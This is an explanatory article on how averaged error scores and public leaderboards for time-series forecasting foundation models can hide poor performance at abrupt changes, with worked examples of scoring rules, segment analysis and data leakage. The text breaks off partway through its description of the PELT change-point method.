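# How average error scores hide failures of forecasting models at abrupt changes, and how to test for them

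## Forecasts, error scores and regimes: what the reader needs first

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly load on a power grid, the daily sales of a shop or the number of cars that pass a sensor every five minutes. Forecasting a time series means predicting its next values from its past ones. Power companies, retailers and operators of data centres depend on such forecasts, and they usually choose between models by average error, which is the size of a model's misses averaged over many series and time steps. Because most of those steps are uneventful, a model can have a low average error and still do badly in the few hours when a price jumps, a road jams or a trend reverses, which are often the hours that matter most to the people who use the forecast.

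### Testing a model origin by origin

Suppose a series has run from $y_1$ to $y_t$ and a model must predict the next $H$ values, $y_{t+1}, \dots, y_{t+H}$. The time $t$ is the forecast origin, and $H$ is the horizon. The model's input is the most recent stretch of the series, called the context window, and it receives nothing from before that window. The window's length differs from model to model. The Forecasting Company trims longer series to their last 8,192 steps for its model t0, according to the technical report *t0* (2026). In *Timestral*, the report on a model from the French company Mistral, Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues (2026) used windows of 32,768 steps in the last stage of training. They time the model on a smaller, everyday task, in which it receives about three weeks of quarter-hourly values and predicts the next day's 96 values. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard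 Can Establish* (2026) points out that no public leaderboard records how much history a model receives.

A single forecast can be accurate by luck, so testers put the origin at the start of a test period, let the model forecast $H$ steps without access to later data, record the errors, move the origin forward and repeat until the period ends. Forecasters call this rolling evaluation, or rolling-origin backtesting. *Introducing t0-beta* (The Forecasting Company, 2026) reports that Macrocosm, a company that models the US grid, tested the model t0-beta this way on hourly Texas electricity prices in four zones from January 2024 to May 2026. Each forecast had its origin at 09:00 on the day before and used only information available at that hour, including 21 covariates (additional inputs such as load, outages and weather). If no day is missing, the test has more than 800 origins, each with 24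 hourly errors in each of four zones, or roughly 80,000 errors to average.

Successive forecasts often overlap. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) describes a running log of forecasts of carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity, in nine Nordic price zones. Each forecast is timestamped and lost days are never filled in afterwards, which keeps later knowledge out. Every model forecasts the next 96 hours from midnight UTC each day, so each hour falls within four of a model's forecasts. If the series jumps at noon on Thursday, the forecasts from Monday to Thursday were all made before the jump, and Friday's is the first with the jump in its context window. One jump therefore affects the errors of four forecasts, so a test can contain far fewer events than its number of bad forecasts suggests.

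### Scores for single values

The simplest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each miss before averaging:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the forecast of $y_i$ and $n$ is the number of values forecast. The MSE gives large misses more weight because it squares them. Misses of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have an MAE of 3 and an MSE of 9, while misses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same MAE but an MSE of 21.

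The choice between MAE and MSE also affects which forecast scores best. On average, a forecast of the median has the lowest MAE and a forecast of the mean the lowest MSE, and for rare events the median and mean can be far apart. *Chronos-3* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news article on Amazon's latest forecasting model, gives the example of a product that sells once a week, on a random day. A forecast of zero for every day has an MAE of 1/7, or 0.14. A forecast of 1/7 for every day has an MAE of 0.24, even though it gets the weekly total right. The forecast that never predicts a sale is therefore better by MAE, but the forecast of 1/7 is better by MSE, with 0.12 against 0.14. If developers train a model on absolute error, it will tend to ignore any jump that is less than 50% likely, so some of its failure at jumps comes from the score rather than from a lack of ability.

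An MAE of 14 dollars could be excellent or dreadful, depending on how much prices move. The usual standard of comparison is the seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the last season: next Monday's sales will equal last Monday's. (The plain naive forecast repeats the last value.) The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's MAE by the average miss of the seasonal-naive forecast. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, a framework for evaluating forecasts under different conditions, list it as one of the two scores of the M4 competition, a contest over 100,000 series. With a season of $m$ steps, and with the divisor taken from the history before the origin, as is common, the formula is

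$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{t-m}\sum_{j=1}^{t-m}|y_{j+m}-y_j|$$

where $Q$ is the average change from one season to the next in that history.

In the series 10, 20, 12, 22, 11, 21, which has a season of two steps, the values changed by 2, 2, 1 and 1 from one season to the next. The average change, 1.5, is the divisor in MASE. If a model forecasts 12 and 22 and the true values turn out to be 12 and 24, its MAE is 1 and its MASE is 0.67. The seasonal-naive forecast, 11 and 21, has a MASE of 1.33. After a calm history the divisor is small, so missing a jump produces a very large MASE. The same error gets a lower MASE if the history already contains a jump, because the divisor is larger.

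Skill expresses the same kind of comparison as a percentage. It is one minus the model's error divided by the error of a reference forecast on the same cases. In the Texas test, t0-beta had an MAE of $14.46 per megawatt-hour. The reference forecast copied the latest complete day, which at 09:00 is two days before the target day, and had an MAE of $23.57, so t0-beta's skill was 39%.

### Scores for distributions and intervals

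Most current models output a range of possible values rather than one number, usually in the form of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. Timestral predicts 21 of them for each step, from 0.01 to 0.99. Petralia and colleagues train it with the pinball loss, which for a quantile $\hat q_\tau$ at level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(e) = \max\big(\tau e,\ (\tau-1)e\big), \qquad e = y-\hat q_\tau$$

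If the 0.9 quantile is 100 and the outcome is 120, the loss is 18. If the outcome is 80, the loss is only 2, because we expect 90% of outcomes to fall below the 0.9 quantile.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to an outcome of at most $x$. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y-\hat q_\tau)\,d\tau$$

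where $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 once $x$ has reached the true value and 0 before. Lower is better, and the right-hand form explains why testers can approximate the score by averaging pinball losses over a handful of quantiles. For a forecast of a single value the CRPS is just the absolute error. For anything else it takes account of how the probability was spread. Suppose a series will either stay at 0 or jump to 10, with even odds. A point forecast of 5 is wrong by 5 whatever happens. A forecast that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10 has a CRPS of 2.5 in both cases. (CRPS is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution.)

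A prediction interval is the stretch between two quantiles. The 80% interval usually runs from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile. Coverage is the share of true values that land inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\ell_i\le y_i\le u_i\}$$

with $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ for the lower and upper ends. In the Texas test the nominal 80% interval covered 75% of prices, so the model was somewhat too sure of itself. Coverage needs a look at the width as well, since an absurdly wide interval covers everything. And it is an average over time steps, exactly like the MAE.

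### Foundation models and zero-shot forecasting

Classical methods such as ARIMA, which predicts from a weighted sum of past values and past errors, usually learn from the history of one series. Neural networks can learn from many related series at once, but developers still typically train them from scratch for each dataset, as Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) explains. A time series foundation model is a forecasting model pretrained on a large and mixed collection of series and then applied to new ones. In zero-shot forecasting, the model is not trained on the new series at all, so its weights stay fixed and it predicts only from the context window and any covariates.

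A test is zero-shot only if the model never trained on the test data, which is hard to guarantee. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), cites a count by Meyer and colleagues, who found that only 6% of the 401 datasets used across 22 published models had never appeared in any of those models' training data. Even a dataset that the model never trained on can share a shock, such as the COVID pandemic, with series in its training data.

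Petralia and colleagues offer a useful way to think about what such a model does. Let $f$ stand for a process that could have produced the history, for example "steady with some noise" or "steady until something jumps". The ideal forecast then averages over all such processes, each weighted by how well it fits the history and how common it was to begin with:

$$p(y_{t+1:t+H}\mid y_{1:t}) = \int p(y_{t+1:t+H}\mid y_{1:t},f)\;p(f\mid y_{1:t})\,df$$

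Training teaches the network to approximate this integral rather than compute it, and the training data determine how common each process is. If the data contain too much unpredictable variation, the forecasts are too wide even for regular series, and if they contain too little, the model becomes overconfident. Developers know this and deliberately include abrupt changes. The synthetic series behind Timestral include regime changes, level shifts and localised events, and Amazon added spikes, level changes and trends to the synthetic series for Chronos-3. Current models have therefore been trained on many jumps, so tests should check whether they give a jump the right weight in a particular series at a particular moment.

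The leading models change every few months. Google Research released *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026, with 331 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Timestral followed on 15 October in four sizes, from 5 to 209 million. Amazon's *Chronos-2* (2025) has 120 million, and the largest version of Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, has 2.45 billion. The software company H2O.ai released TimeH2O-v1, with 108 million parameters, in late October (Mitchell, 2026, *H2O.ai launches TimeH2O-v1 forecasting model, tops fev-bench*). Amazon released Chronos-3 in early December in five sizes with open weights, and according to Darth Sahara its largest version ranked first on the three main public benchmarks, with all results from tests that Amazon chose.

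Hyndman wrote in August 2026 that these models had changed how forecasts are made but had not yet been shown to make them more accurate in general, mainly because many papers compare them with badly tuned classical methods. The Nordic carbon-intensity comparison is harder to dismiss on that ground, because its authors registered their analysis in advance. Timestral-209M had a mean absolute percentage error of 6.2%, against 7.6% for a seasonal version of ARIMA and 7.3% for gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method. These scores are also averages, and they cover only one quantity in one region.

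### Regimes, segments and kinds of change

A regime is a lasting state of a system with its own typical behaviour. Traffic on a motorway flows freely or it is congested, and speeds behave quite differently in the two. A segment is a set of time steps or forecasts that testers score separately from the rest. Cerqueira and colleagues write the loss under a condition as an ordinary average that runs only over the steps that satisfy it. For a segment $S$ with $|S|$ steps the MAE becomes

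$$\text{MAE}_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

"Abrupt change" can mean several things. The table gives a short series for each, with the errors of a naive forecast that repeats the last value.

| Change | Example series | Misses of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 10, 11, 10, 11, 30, 31, 30, 31 | 1, 1, 1, 19, 1, 1, 1 |
| Change of slope | 10, 11, 12, 13, 16, 19, 22, 25 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
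| One-off spike | 10, 11, 10, 11, 30, 11, 10, 11 | 1, 1, 1, 19, 19, 1, 1 |
| Switch between recurring regimes | 10, 11, 10, 11, 30, 31, 30, 11, 10, 11, 30, 31 | 1, 1, 1, 19, 1, 1, 19, 1, 1, 19, 1 |
| Permanent break | 10, 11, 10, 11, 30, 22, 35, 19 | 1, 1, 1, 19, 8, 13, 16 |

The naive forecast makes one large error at a level jump and two at a spike, because it repeats the spike after it has passed. A change of slope makes its error larger at every step from then on, but no single error is dramatic. When regimes recur, a long enough context window includes earlier periods in the high state, so a model could learn how long that state tends to last. In the example of a permanent break, both the level and the size of the fluctuations change and the old behaviour does not come back, so the earlier history becomes a poor guide.

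The level jump, the spike, the regime switch and the permanent break all begin with 10, 11, 10, 11, 30. Right after the 30, no model can tell them apart from the numbers alone. It can at best spread its probability over a return to 10, a stay near 30 and something wilder, in proportions based on experience. Sometimes people know more than the numbers show. Darth Sahara describes a shop whose only sales history is a month of trial opening with short hours, and whose staff know that normal business starts on Saturday. Chronos-3 can use such information after a large language model translates it into a fixed vocabulary of events, and on Amazon's own test this kind of text cut the forecast error by about 30% on average.

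Hyndman lists robustness to structural breaks and regime changes among the things that benchmarks rarely report. The Texas test also leaves it out. Its $14.46 score is an average over tens of thousands of hourly prices. The Forecasting Company acknowledges that extreme price spikes remain difficult for the model, but the average doesn't show how difficult.

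## How averaging hides a rare failure, and what public leaderboards show

An average like the $14.46 from Texas combines a small error in ordinary hours with a large one during price spikes, and many different pairs of errors would give the same figure. To see how they combine, assign every forecast window to exactly one segment and let $w_s$ be the share of windows in segment $s$. If all windows have the same length, the overall MAE is

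$$\text{MAE}=\sum_s w_s\,\text{MAE}_s, \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1$$

A segment's weight is its share of the windows and nothing else. What an error there costs does not enter the formula. Take two imaginary models whose misses all have the same size within a segment:

| Model | Miss in calm windows (95%) | Miss in change windows (5%) | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 2.90 | 23.8 |
| B | 2.5 | 12 | 2.975 | 13.1 |

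Model A has the lower MAE, although its errors at changes are two thirds larger than B's. Its error is 0.5 lower in calm windows, which reduces its average by 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 relative to B's, while its error is 8 higher at changes, which adds only 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. When changes make up 5% of the windows, reducing the error in calm windows by 1 outweighs any increase of less than 19 at changes. When they make up 1%, it outweighs any increase of less than 99.

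The ranking also depends on how many changes fall in the test period. If 6% of the windows contained changes, A's MAE would be 3.08 and B's 3.07, so B would rank first even though neither model had become better or worse. A test over a year with unusually few changes can therefore produce a different ranking from a test over a normal year.

### Squared error and coverage

Squared error reverses the ranking in this example, but model A still ranks first when changes are rarer. It has the lower MAE when changes make up less than 5.9% of the windows, and the lower MSE when they make up less than 0.9%. Many of the events that people worry about occur in less than 0.9% of windows.

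An MSE is also as ambiguous as an MAE. A model that missed by 4.9 in every window, calm or not, would have about the same MSE as model A. A single large miss can dominate the MSE. In a test of 1,000 windows, one miss of 200 adds 40, which is more than everything else in the table combined. A low MSE at changes can also come from hedging, because forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error. If a series is equally likely to stay at 0 or jump to 10, a forecast of 5 has an expected squared error of 25, compared with 50 for a forecast of either 0 or 10.

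Coverage splits up by segment in the same way as the MAE:

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_s w_s\,\text{coverage}_s$$

Suppose an 80% interval contains 82% of the true values in calm windows and 42% in change windows. If 5% of windows are change windows, its overall coverage is 0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 42% = 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. It could miss every value in the change windows and still reach 80% by covering about 84% of the rest. The 75% coverage in the Texas test could mean either that the intervals were always slightly too narrow, or that they covered 78% of ordinary prices and 18% of prices in the most turbulent 5% of hours.

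### Averages of averages

Public benchmarks average several times over. TIME, a benchmark by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), has 50 datasets and 98 tasks, each of which pairs a dataset with a horizon. Within a task, the researchers average a model's error over the steps of a window, over all windows, over every measured quantity and over every series. They then divide this average by the error of the seasonal-naive forecast on the same task, and take the geometric mean of the 98 ratios:

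$$\text{score}=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{98}\frac{E_k^{\text{model}}}{E_k^{\text{seasonal naive}}}\right)^{1/98}$$

A score of 1 matches the seasonal-naive forecast, and lower is better. One of the datasets is a single series of Finnish traffic data with a value every 15 minutes. The task with the shortest horizon divides its 31-day test period, or 2,976 values, into 186 four-hour windows. If a model's error were ten times its usual size during a two-hour jam that month, those 8 values would contribute 2.6% of its total error on the task. A second model with twice that error in the jam and the same error elsewhere would have a 2.6% higher error on the task, but its overall score would be only 0.03% worse after the 98th root is taken. Two tasks with longer horizons use the same month, so the total effect could reach 0.08%. In mid-October 2026, the two best models on TIME were 0.24% apart.

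A failure at changes in every dataset would affect the score much more. If model A halved its misses at changes, from 20 to 10, in all 98 tasks, its score would improve by 17%. But reducing its misses in calm periods from 2 to 1.47 would improve the score by the same amount, and nobody could tell from the score which had happened.

Benchmarks use the geometric mean because it prevents a few difficult tasks from dominating the result, but it also gives less weight to rare, large errors. If a model has half the baseline's error on three tasks and four times the baseline's error on a fourth, the arithmetic mean of these ratios is 1.38, which is worse than the baseline, while the geometric mean is 0.84, which is clearly better.

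The choice of datasets also affects which model looks best. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Roque and colleagues that 46% of the models compared could each look like the best one if four suitable test datasets were chosen.

### ModelRadar: one winner overall, others under particular conditions

Cerqueira and colleagues designed ModelRadar to break down such averages. They tested 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from past forecasting competitions. Eight were classical methods, four were machine-learning regressions such as gradient boosting, and twelve were neural networks. Each method forecast the last 12 months or 4 quarters of every series. They scored the forecasts by symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each error by the average size of the forecast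 and the true value.

The neural network NHITS, which reads a series at several sampling rates at once, had the lowest overall error. ETS came next. It is a form of exponential smoothing, a classical method in which the weight of past values fades with their age. Most of the 24 methods had a SMAPE between 0.05 and 0.07, so the differences were small. The researchers then compared ten methods, including the strongest, under separate conditions:

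| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| All observations | NHITS best, then ETS |
| Normal observations | NHITS best |
| Anomalous observations | ETS, Theta and the neural network TFT ahead of NHITS |
| First step of the forecast | ETS and Theta best |
| Last step of the forecast | NHITS best |
| Stationary series | Theta best |
| Non-stationary series | NHITS best |
| Hardest 10% of series | Simple exponential smoothing best, then ETS and Theta |

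Theta, another classical method, combines exponential smoothing with a long-term trend. The "hardest" series are those on which the seasonal-naive forecast had its largest errors. A "stationary" series is, roughly, one that keeps returning to the same level.

The ranking therefore changes on unusual observations, where much simpler methods beat NHITS. TFT, which is also a neural network, beat NHITS there too, so the result doesn't count against all neural networks. NHITS had the lowest expected shortfall, which is a model's error on the worst tenth of its series, while ETS did poorly by that measure. When the researchers treated differences of less than 10% as ties, NHITS and ETS tied on many series. NHITS led the overall average partly because ETS failed badly on a minority of series. In this case the average did reflect a rare failure, but it was a failure on particular series rather than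 at particular moments.

The definition of an anomaly limits what we can conclude about jumps from this result. Cerqueira and colleagues count an observation as anomalous if it lies outside the 99% prediction interval of the seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats last year's value. If sales doubled six months before the forecast origin, the first six months of the test year could all count as anomalies, although the new level was already visible in the history. Exponential smoothing adapts quickly to a new level, so some of its advantage may come from following changes that had already happened. SMAPE also gives little extra weight to the largest jumps, because it can never exceed 200%. If the forecast is 10, the error is 100% when the true value is 30 and 187% when it is 300.

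None of the 24 methods was a time series foundation model. For those, the public evidence consists mostly of leaderboards.

### How GIFT-Eval and fev-bench combine their results

GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 23 datasets in seven domains, with sampling rates from once per second to once per year. *t0* explains that the benchmark's overall score, like that of TIME, is a geometric mean of the ratios of a model's error to that of the seasonal-naive forecast. GIFT-Eval reports MASE for single-value forecasts and an approximate CRPS for forecast distributions. For the CRPS, it adds up the pinball losses of all series in a dataset before comparing them with the baseline, so series with large values have the most weight. If a series that normally stays near 10 jumps to 30, the resulting miss of 20 is small next to an everyday miss of 100 in a series near 10,000. MASE avoids this problem because it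 scales the errors in each series by that series' own history.

Analysts usually break down GIFT-Eval results by domain, sampling frequency or horizon. Even these coarse breakdowns change the order of models. In *t0*, the smaller model t0-alpha ranked 11th of 17 models overall, but 12th on the 55 tasks with short horizons and 6th on the 21 tasks with the longest horizons.

The benchmark fev-bench has 100 tasks, of which 42 come with covariates and 35 ask for forecasts of several quantities together. Its main score is a skill score based on the scaled quantile loss, which is the pinball loss divided by the series' average change from one season to the next:

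$$\text{skill}=1-\left(\prod_{k=1}^{100}\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{L_k^{\text{model}}}{L_k^{\text{seasonal naive}}},\,0.01,\,100\right)\right)^{1/100}$$

With clipping, a model that does more than 100 times worse than the baseline on a task is scored as exactly 100 times worse. The benchmark also reports how often one model beats another on individual tasks.

These are the scores of some leading models as of 15 October 2026, from *Timestral*:

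| Model | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS | TIME MASE | TIME CRPS | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 0.658 | 0.446 | 0.626 | 0.522 | 50.4% |
| t0-gamma | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 49.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.456 | 0.640 | 0.536 | 49.0% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.662 | 0.556 | 47.3% |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 0.696 | 0.476 | 0.642 | 0.539 | 44.4% |

Timestral-209M ranked first on all of these measures. Mistral counted 83 comparable entries on GIFT-Eval, 35 on TIME and 37 on fev-bench. The table predates the later leaders, TimeH2O-v1 and Chronos-3.

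On average, all of these models are far better than the seasonal-naive forecast, and the best have very similar scores. On GIFT-Eval, Timestral-209M leads the smaller Timestral-123M by 0.2% in MASE. A lead that small is almost no evidence of which model does better at abrupt changes. Suppose a new model had calm misses of 1.9, compared with 2 for model A in the first table, but misses of 21.8 at changes, compared with A's 20. Its MAE would be 0.2% lower than A's, even though its misses at changes would be 9% larger.

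Hyndman criticised leaderboards in August 2026 because an aggregate score over many datasets and domains can hide large differences on the kind of series that a particular business needs to forecast. The results for individual tasks on fev-bench support this. In September, t0-beta had a higher skill score than Toto-2.0-2.5B, 46.7% against 44.4%, but it had the lower loss on only 46 of the 100 tasks, according to The Forecasting Company's win counts. It won 29 of the 42 tasks with covariates and 17 of the 58 without. A company that forecasts from past values alone would therefore have had good reason to prefer Toto-2.0-2.5B, despite its lower score. Hyndman recommends that organisations run a rolling-origin test on their own data, with properly tuned classical methods for comparison.

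### What TIME's structural groups reveal

Neither GIFT-Eval nor fev-bench has a slice for abrupt changes. TIME comes closer, because Qiao and colleagues also group its series by their behaviour. They separate each series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and compute seven features:

- the strength of the trend, and how close it is to a straight line
- the strength of the seasonal pattern, and how similar one season is to the next
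- how strongly each value of the remainder depends on the one before
- how irregular the whole series is
- whether the series is stationary

For each of the first six, a series counts as "high" if its value is above the median for all series in the benchmark. The seventh is the result of a statistical test, which classifies 16.6% of the series as non-stationary. Users can then rank models on a subset of the series, such as those with a strong trend.

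Model rankings differ between the groups. Among the 12 models in the original comparison, Chronos-2 was the best on stationary series, but TimesFM-2.5 beat it on non-stationary ones. The first version of Toto ranked third on non-stationary series and sixth on stationary ones. Most models also had a larger advantage over the seasonal-naive forecast on non-stationary series. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which forecasts poorly when a series moves away from last season's values, so the larger advantage is not evidence that the models forecast changes well.

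The features are hard to use in a test of abrupt changes because each one describes a whole series. The electricity-price dataset in TIME has 52,416 hourly values per series. A two-day price spike covers less than 0.1% of them, so it hardly affects any feature, and the windows around it get the same label as the thousands of ordinary windows. Non-stationarity doesn't reliably indicate abrupt changes either. A series can be non-stationary because it drifts slowly for years without a single jump, and traffic that switches between free flow and congestion twice a day can be classified as stationary.

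Some extreme values may be missing from TIME. To remove technical errors, its filter replaces any value more than nine times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) from the local median with the value before it. Qiao and colleagues chose the factor of nine to keep genuine spikes, and it is generous for most data. But if an electricity price has a local median of $30 and an interquartile range of $5, the filter replaces any price above $75, and real price spikes can go far higher.

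Qiao and colleagues acknowledge the limits of scores. They show a window in which TimesFM-2.5 has a good MASE, 0.662, although its forecast misses the spikes that are the main feature of the series. On very variable series, foundation models tend to predict nearly constant lines, which can score competitively. They also found that averaging over individual series instead of tasks changes the ranking of models, and they regard the right level of averaging as an open question. Their evaluation saves the scores and predicted quantiles for every window, so scoring abrupt changes separately would not require rerunning the models.

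### A slice for regime switches

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) added something close to such a slice to GIFT-Eval and to 20 tasks from fev-bench. Its method, CaFE, selects windows by eight structural features, including regime switching. A window qualifies as regime switching if its history contains a lasting change between two levels, the jump is at least four times the local noise, and a two-level description fits at least 20% better than a straight line. CaFE then multiplies the gap between the levels by 1.25 to 2, without changing when the switches occur, and scores the models' forecasts.

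On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE on five of the eight features, but not on regime switching, where Toto 2.0 had 1.85, Chronos-2 had 1.86 and TimesFM-3 had 1.92. On the fev-bench tasks, TimesFM-3 was first on regime switching too, with 0.79 compared with 0.85 for Chronos-2.

The method of averaging changes the results considerably. On the short-horizon tasks with regime switches, TimesFM-2.5 had an average MASE of 2.32, marginally worse than the seasonal-naive forecast's 2.31. When Zhang and colleagues instead divided its MAE on each task by that of the seasonal-naive forecast and took the geometric mean, it scored 28% better than the baseline. TimesFM-3 moved into first place under this second method. A few tasks with very large errors probably explain the discrepancy, because the geometric mean gives them less weight.

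Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the regime-switching score helps people choose a model. They held out groups of datasets, picked three models from the results on the remaining ones, and looked at whether the best model for the held-out windows was among the three. For windows with regime switches, picking by overall error succeeded in 24 of 37 cases and picking by the regime-switching score in 25. Current foundation models that do well overall therefore also tend to do well on series with regime switches, which is evidence against the idea that averages are badly misleading. However, the researchers look for switches in the history, so a window can qualify because of a jump three weeks earlier even if there is no switch in the period to be forecast.

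### Past crises in the training data

Leaderboard scores can also overstate a model's accuracy, because its training data may have included the test data or the events in them. Meyer and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens.

Direct leakage means that the test series were in the training data. The training data of Lag-Llama and Timer, two earlier foundation models, included a dataset of Australian electricity demand on which Chronos and TimesFM were tested zero-shot. Such overlaps are hard to spot because datasets circulate under several names and in altered form. Part of the Australian data, for example, also exists under another name with all values divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues report documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

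Indirect leakage can occur even when the training and test data have no series in common. A model trained on the German stock index DAX up to 2020 has the COVID-19 crash in its training data. If it is then tested on forecasts of the American S&P 500 for the same weeks, it can reproduce the shape of the crash without having learned anything about the American market.

Both kinds should matter more for abrupt changes than for calm periods. In a calm week the context window is usually enough for a good forecast, so remembered data add little. They help much more before a crash, because the context then contains few signs of it. However, Timestral and t0 receive no dates, so they would have to recognise early 2020 from the shape of the series alone. Meyer and colleagues add that a model can transfer a pattern to a series where it doesn't belong, which makes the forecast worse.

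GIFT-Eval comes with a separate training collection of about 230 billion values, and developers who train only on it avoid direct overlap with the test data. TIME uses datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never included. Neither measure prevents leakage through shocks that affect many series at once. TIME's datasets include European COVID figures, oil prices and US unemployment claims, whose upheavals also appear in many other series from the same years. Good results on a famous past crisis are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the next one, while bad results are more informative because any leakage would normally have helped.

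Recording forecasts before the outcome exists avoids both kinds of leakage. The Nordic carbon-intensity log works this way, and Zhang and colleagues list two larger platforms for live evaluation, TS-Arena and Impermanent. According to their comparison, neither platform labels its test cases by temporal structure, so measuring how the models did at abrupt changes requires finding and marking those changes first.

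## Choosing and marking the segments to test

Time series rarely come with their changes marked, so testers must find the changes and decide which forecasts each one affects. Both choices influence the result, because two reasonable methods of finding jumps can select entirely different parts of the same series, and forecasting the day after a jump is a very different task from forecasting the day before one.

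### Before the origin, after it, or on the calendar

Let $\tau$ be the first step at which a series behaves in its new way. For a forecast with its origin at $t$, the change lies in the horizon if $t<\tau\le t+H$ and in the context window if $\tau\le t$, unless it is so old that the window no longer includes it. The same change can therefore lie in the horizon of one forecast and the context window of another. The noon jump in the Nordic carbon-intensity example is in the horizon of Thursday's forecast and in the context window of Friday's.

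When the context window includes the change, the model could adapt to it. The context for Friday's forecast includes twelve hours at the new level, so if the forecast still returns to the old level without good reason, the model has failed. With fewer new values, the model is harder to judge because the jump may be a one-off spike. Testers should therefore record how many steps of the new behaviour the model received, $k=t-\tau+1$, and compare models at equal $k$.

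An abrupt change within the forecast horizon may be impossible to foresee. A history of traffic speeds contains no sign of tomorrow's accident, so every model will miss it, and a large error is little evidence against any of them. A model can still get the probability of such a change right. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a motorway at 6:45 in the morning, with traffic at 55 mph and demand rising. Either the speed holds, or a downstream bottleneck cuts it to 15 mph. The size of a model's error on a single morning depends largely on luck, but the model fails if its predicted distribution leaves out either outcome.

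Other changes are on the calendar, such as weekends, public holidays or the start of a new tariff. If a forecast misses one of these, it did not use information that was available in advance, but this can be the tester's fault as much as the model's. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) gave two foundation models the last 512 quarter-hourly traffic counts, or 128 hours, as context. At 8 a.m. on a Saturday, such a window reaches back only to the start of Monday, so it contains no earlier Saturday from which a model could learn how the day continues.

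### Ways to mark a segment

An advance label uses only what was known at the forecast origin. An outcome-based label uses the values that the model had to forecast, which can make even an ideal forecaster look bad. Most methods can produce either kind, depending on which data the tester feeds into them:

| Method | Input | Settings | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain thresholds | Values in the horizon, or the latest ones before the origin | Cut-off values; how many steps must pass them | Outcome-based with values from the horizon, otherwise advance |
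| Percentile of differences | Absolute differences between successive steps | Percentile; the data that determine it | Outcome-based with differences from the horizon, otherwise advance |
| PELT | Usually the whole series | Cost function, penalty, minimum segment length | Outcome-based |
| Bayesian online detection | Values up to the origin | Expected segment length, model of a segment, alarm level | Advance |
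| Known dates | Timestamps and a list of dates | Which dates and hours count | Advance, if the date was public at the origin |

**Domain thresholds.** Wang and colleagues use two speeds from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, an American engineering reference. They classify a forecast period as free-flowing if a sensor's speed stays above 55 mph at every step, as congested if it stays below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise. The thresholds fit the data well, since speeds at sensors with frequent jams cluster near 18 and 65 mph, with few readings between 30 and 40. But the transition class also includes periods without any switch, such as an hour at a steady 40 mph or an hour at 57 mph with a single reading of 54. The label is outcome-based because it depends on speeds in the forecast period. A tester who wants an advance label could apply the same thresholds to the last speed before the origin.

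The **percentile of differences** method needs no knowledge of the field. The tester computes $|y_t-y_{t-1}|$ for every step and marks those above, say, the 95th percentile. However, about 5% of steps will always qualify, however often the series changes. The method marks a steep but regular morning rise every day, marks a one-off spike twice, and may miss a large rise that takes several steps. The tester should compute the percentile from data before the test period, so that later events don't affect whether an earlier step counts as a change. Using a fixed percentage change as the threshold is no safer. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which rules such as "10% slower than the last version" raised many false alarms.

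**Change-point detection with PELT.** A change-point detector divides a series into stretches of uniform behaviour. PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, comes from Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. Suppose $m$ changes divide a series of $n$ values into $m+1$ segments that end at steps $s_1<\dots<s_{m+1}=n$, with $s_0=0$. PELT finds the division with the smallest value of

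$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\mathcal C\big(y_{s_{i-1}+1:s_i}\big)+\beta m$$

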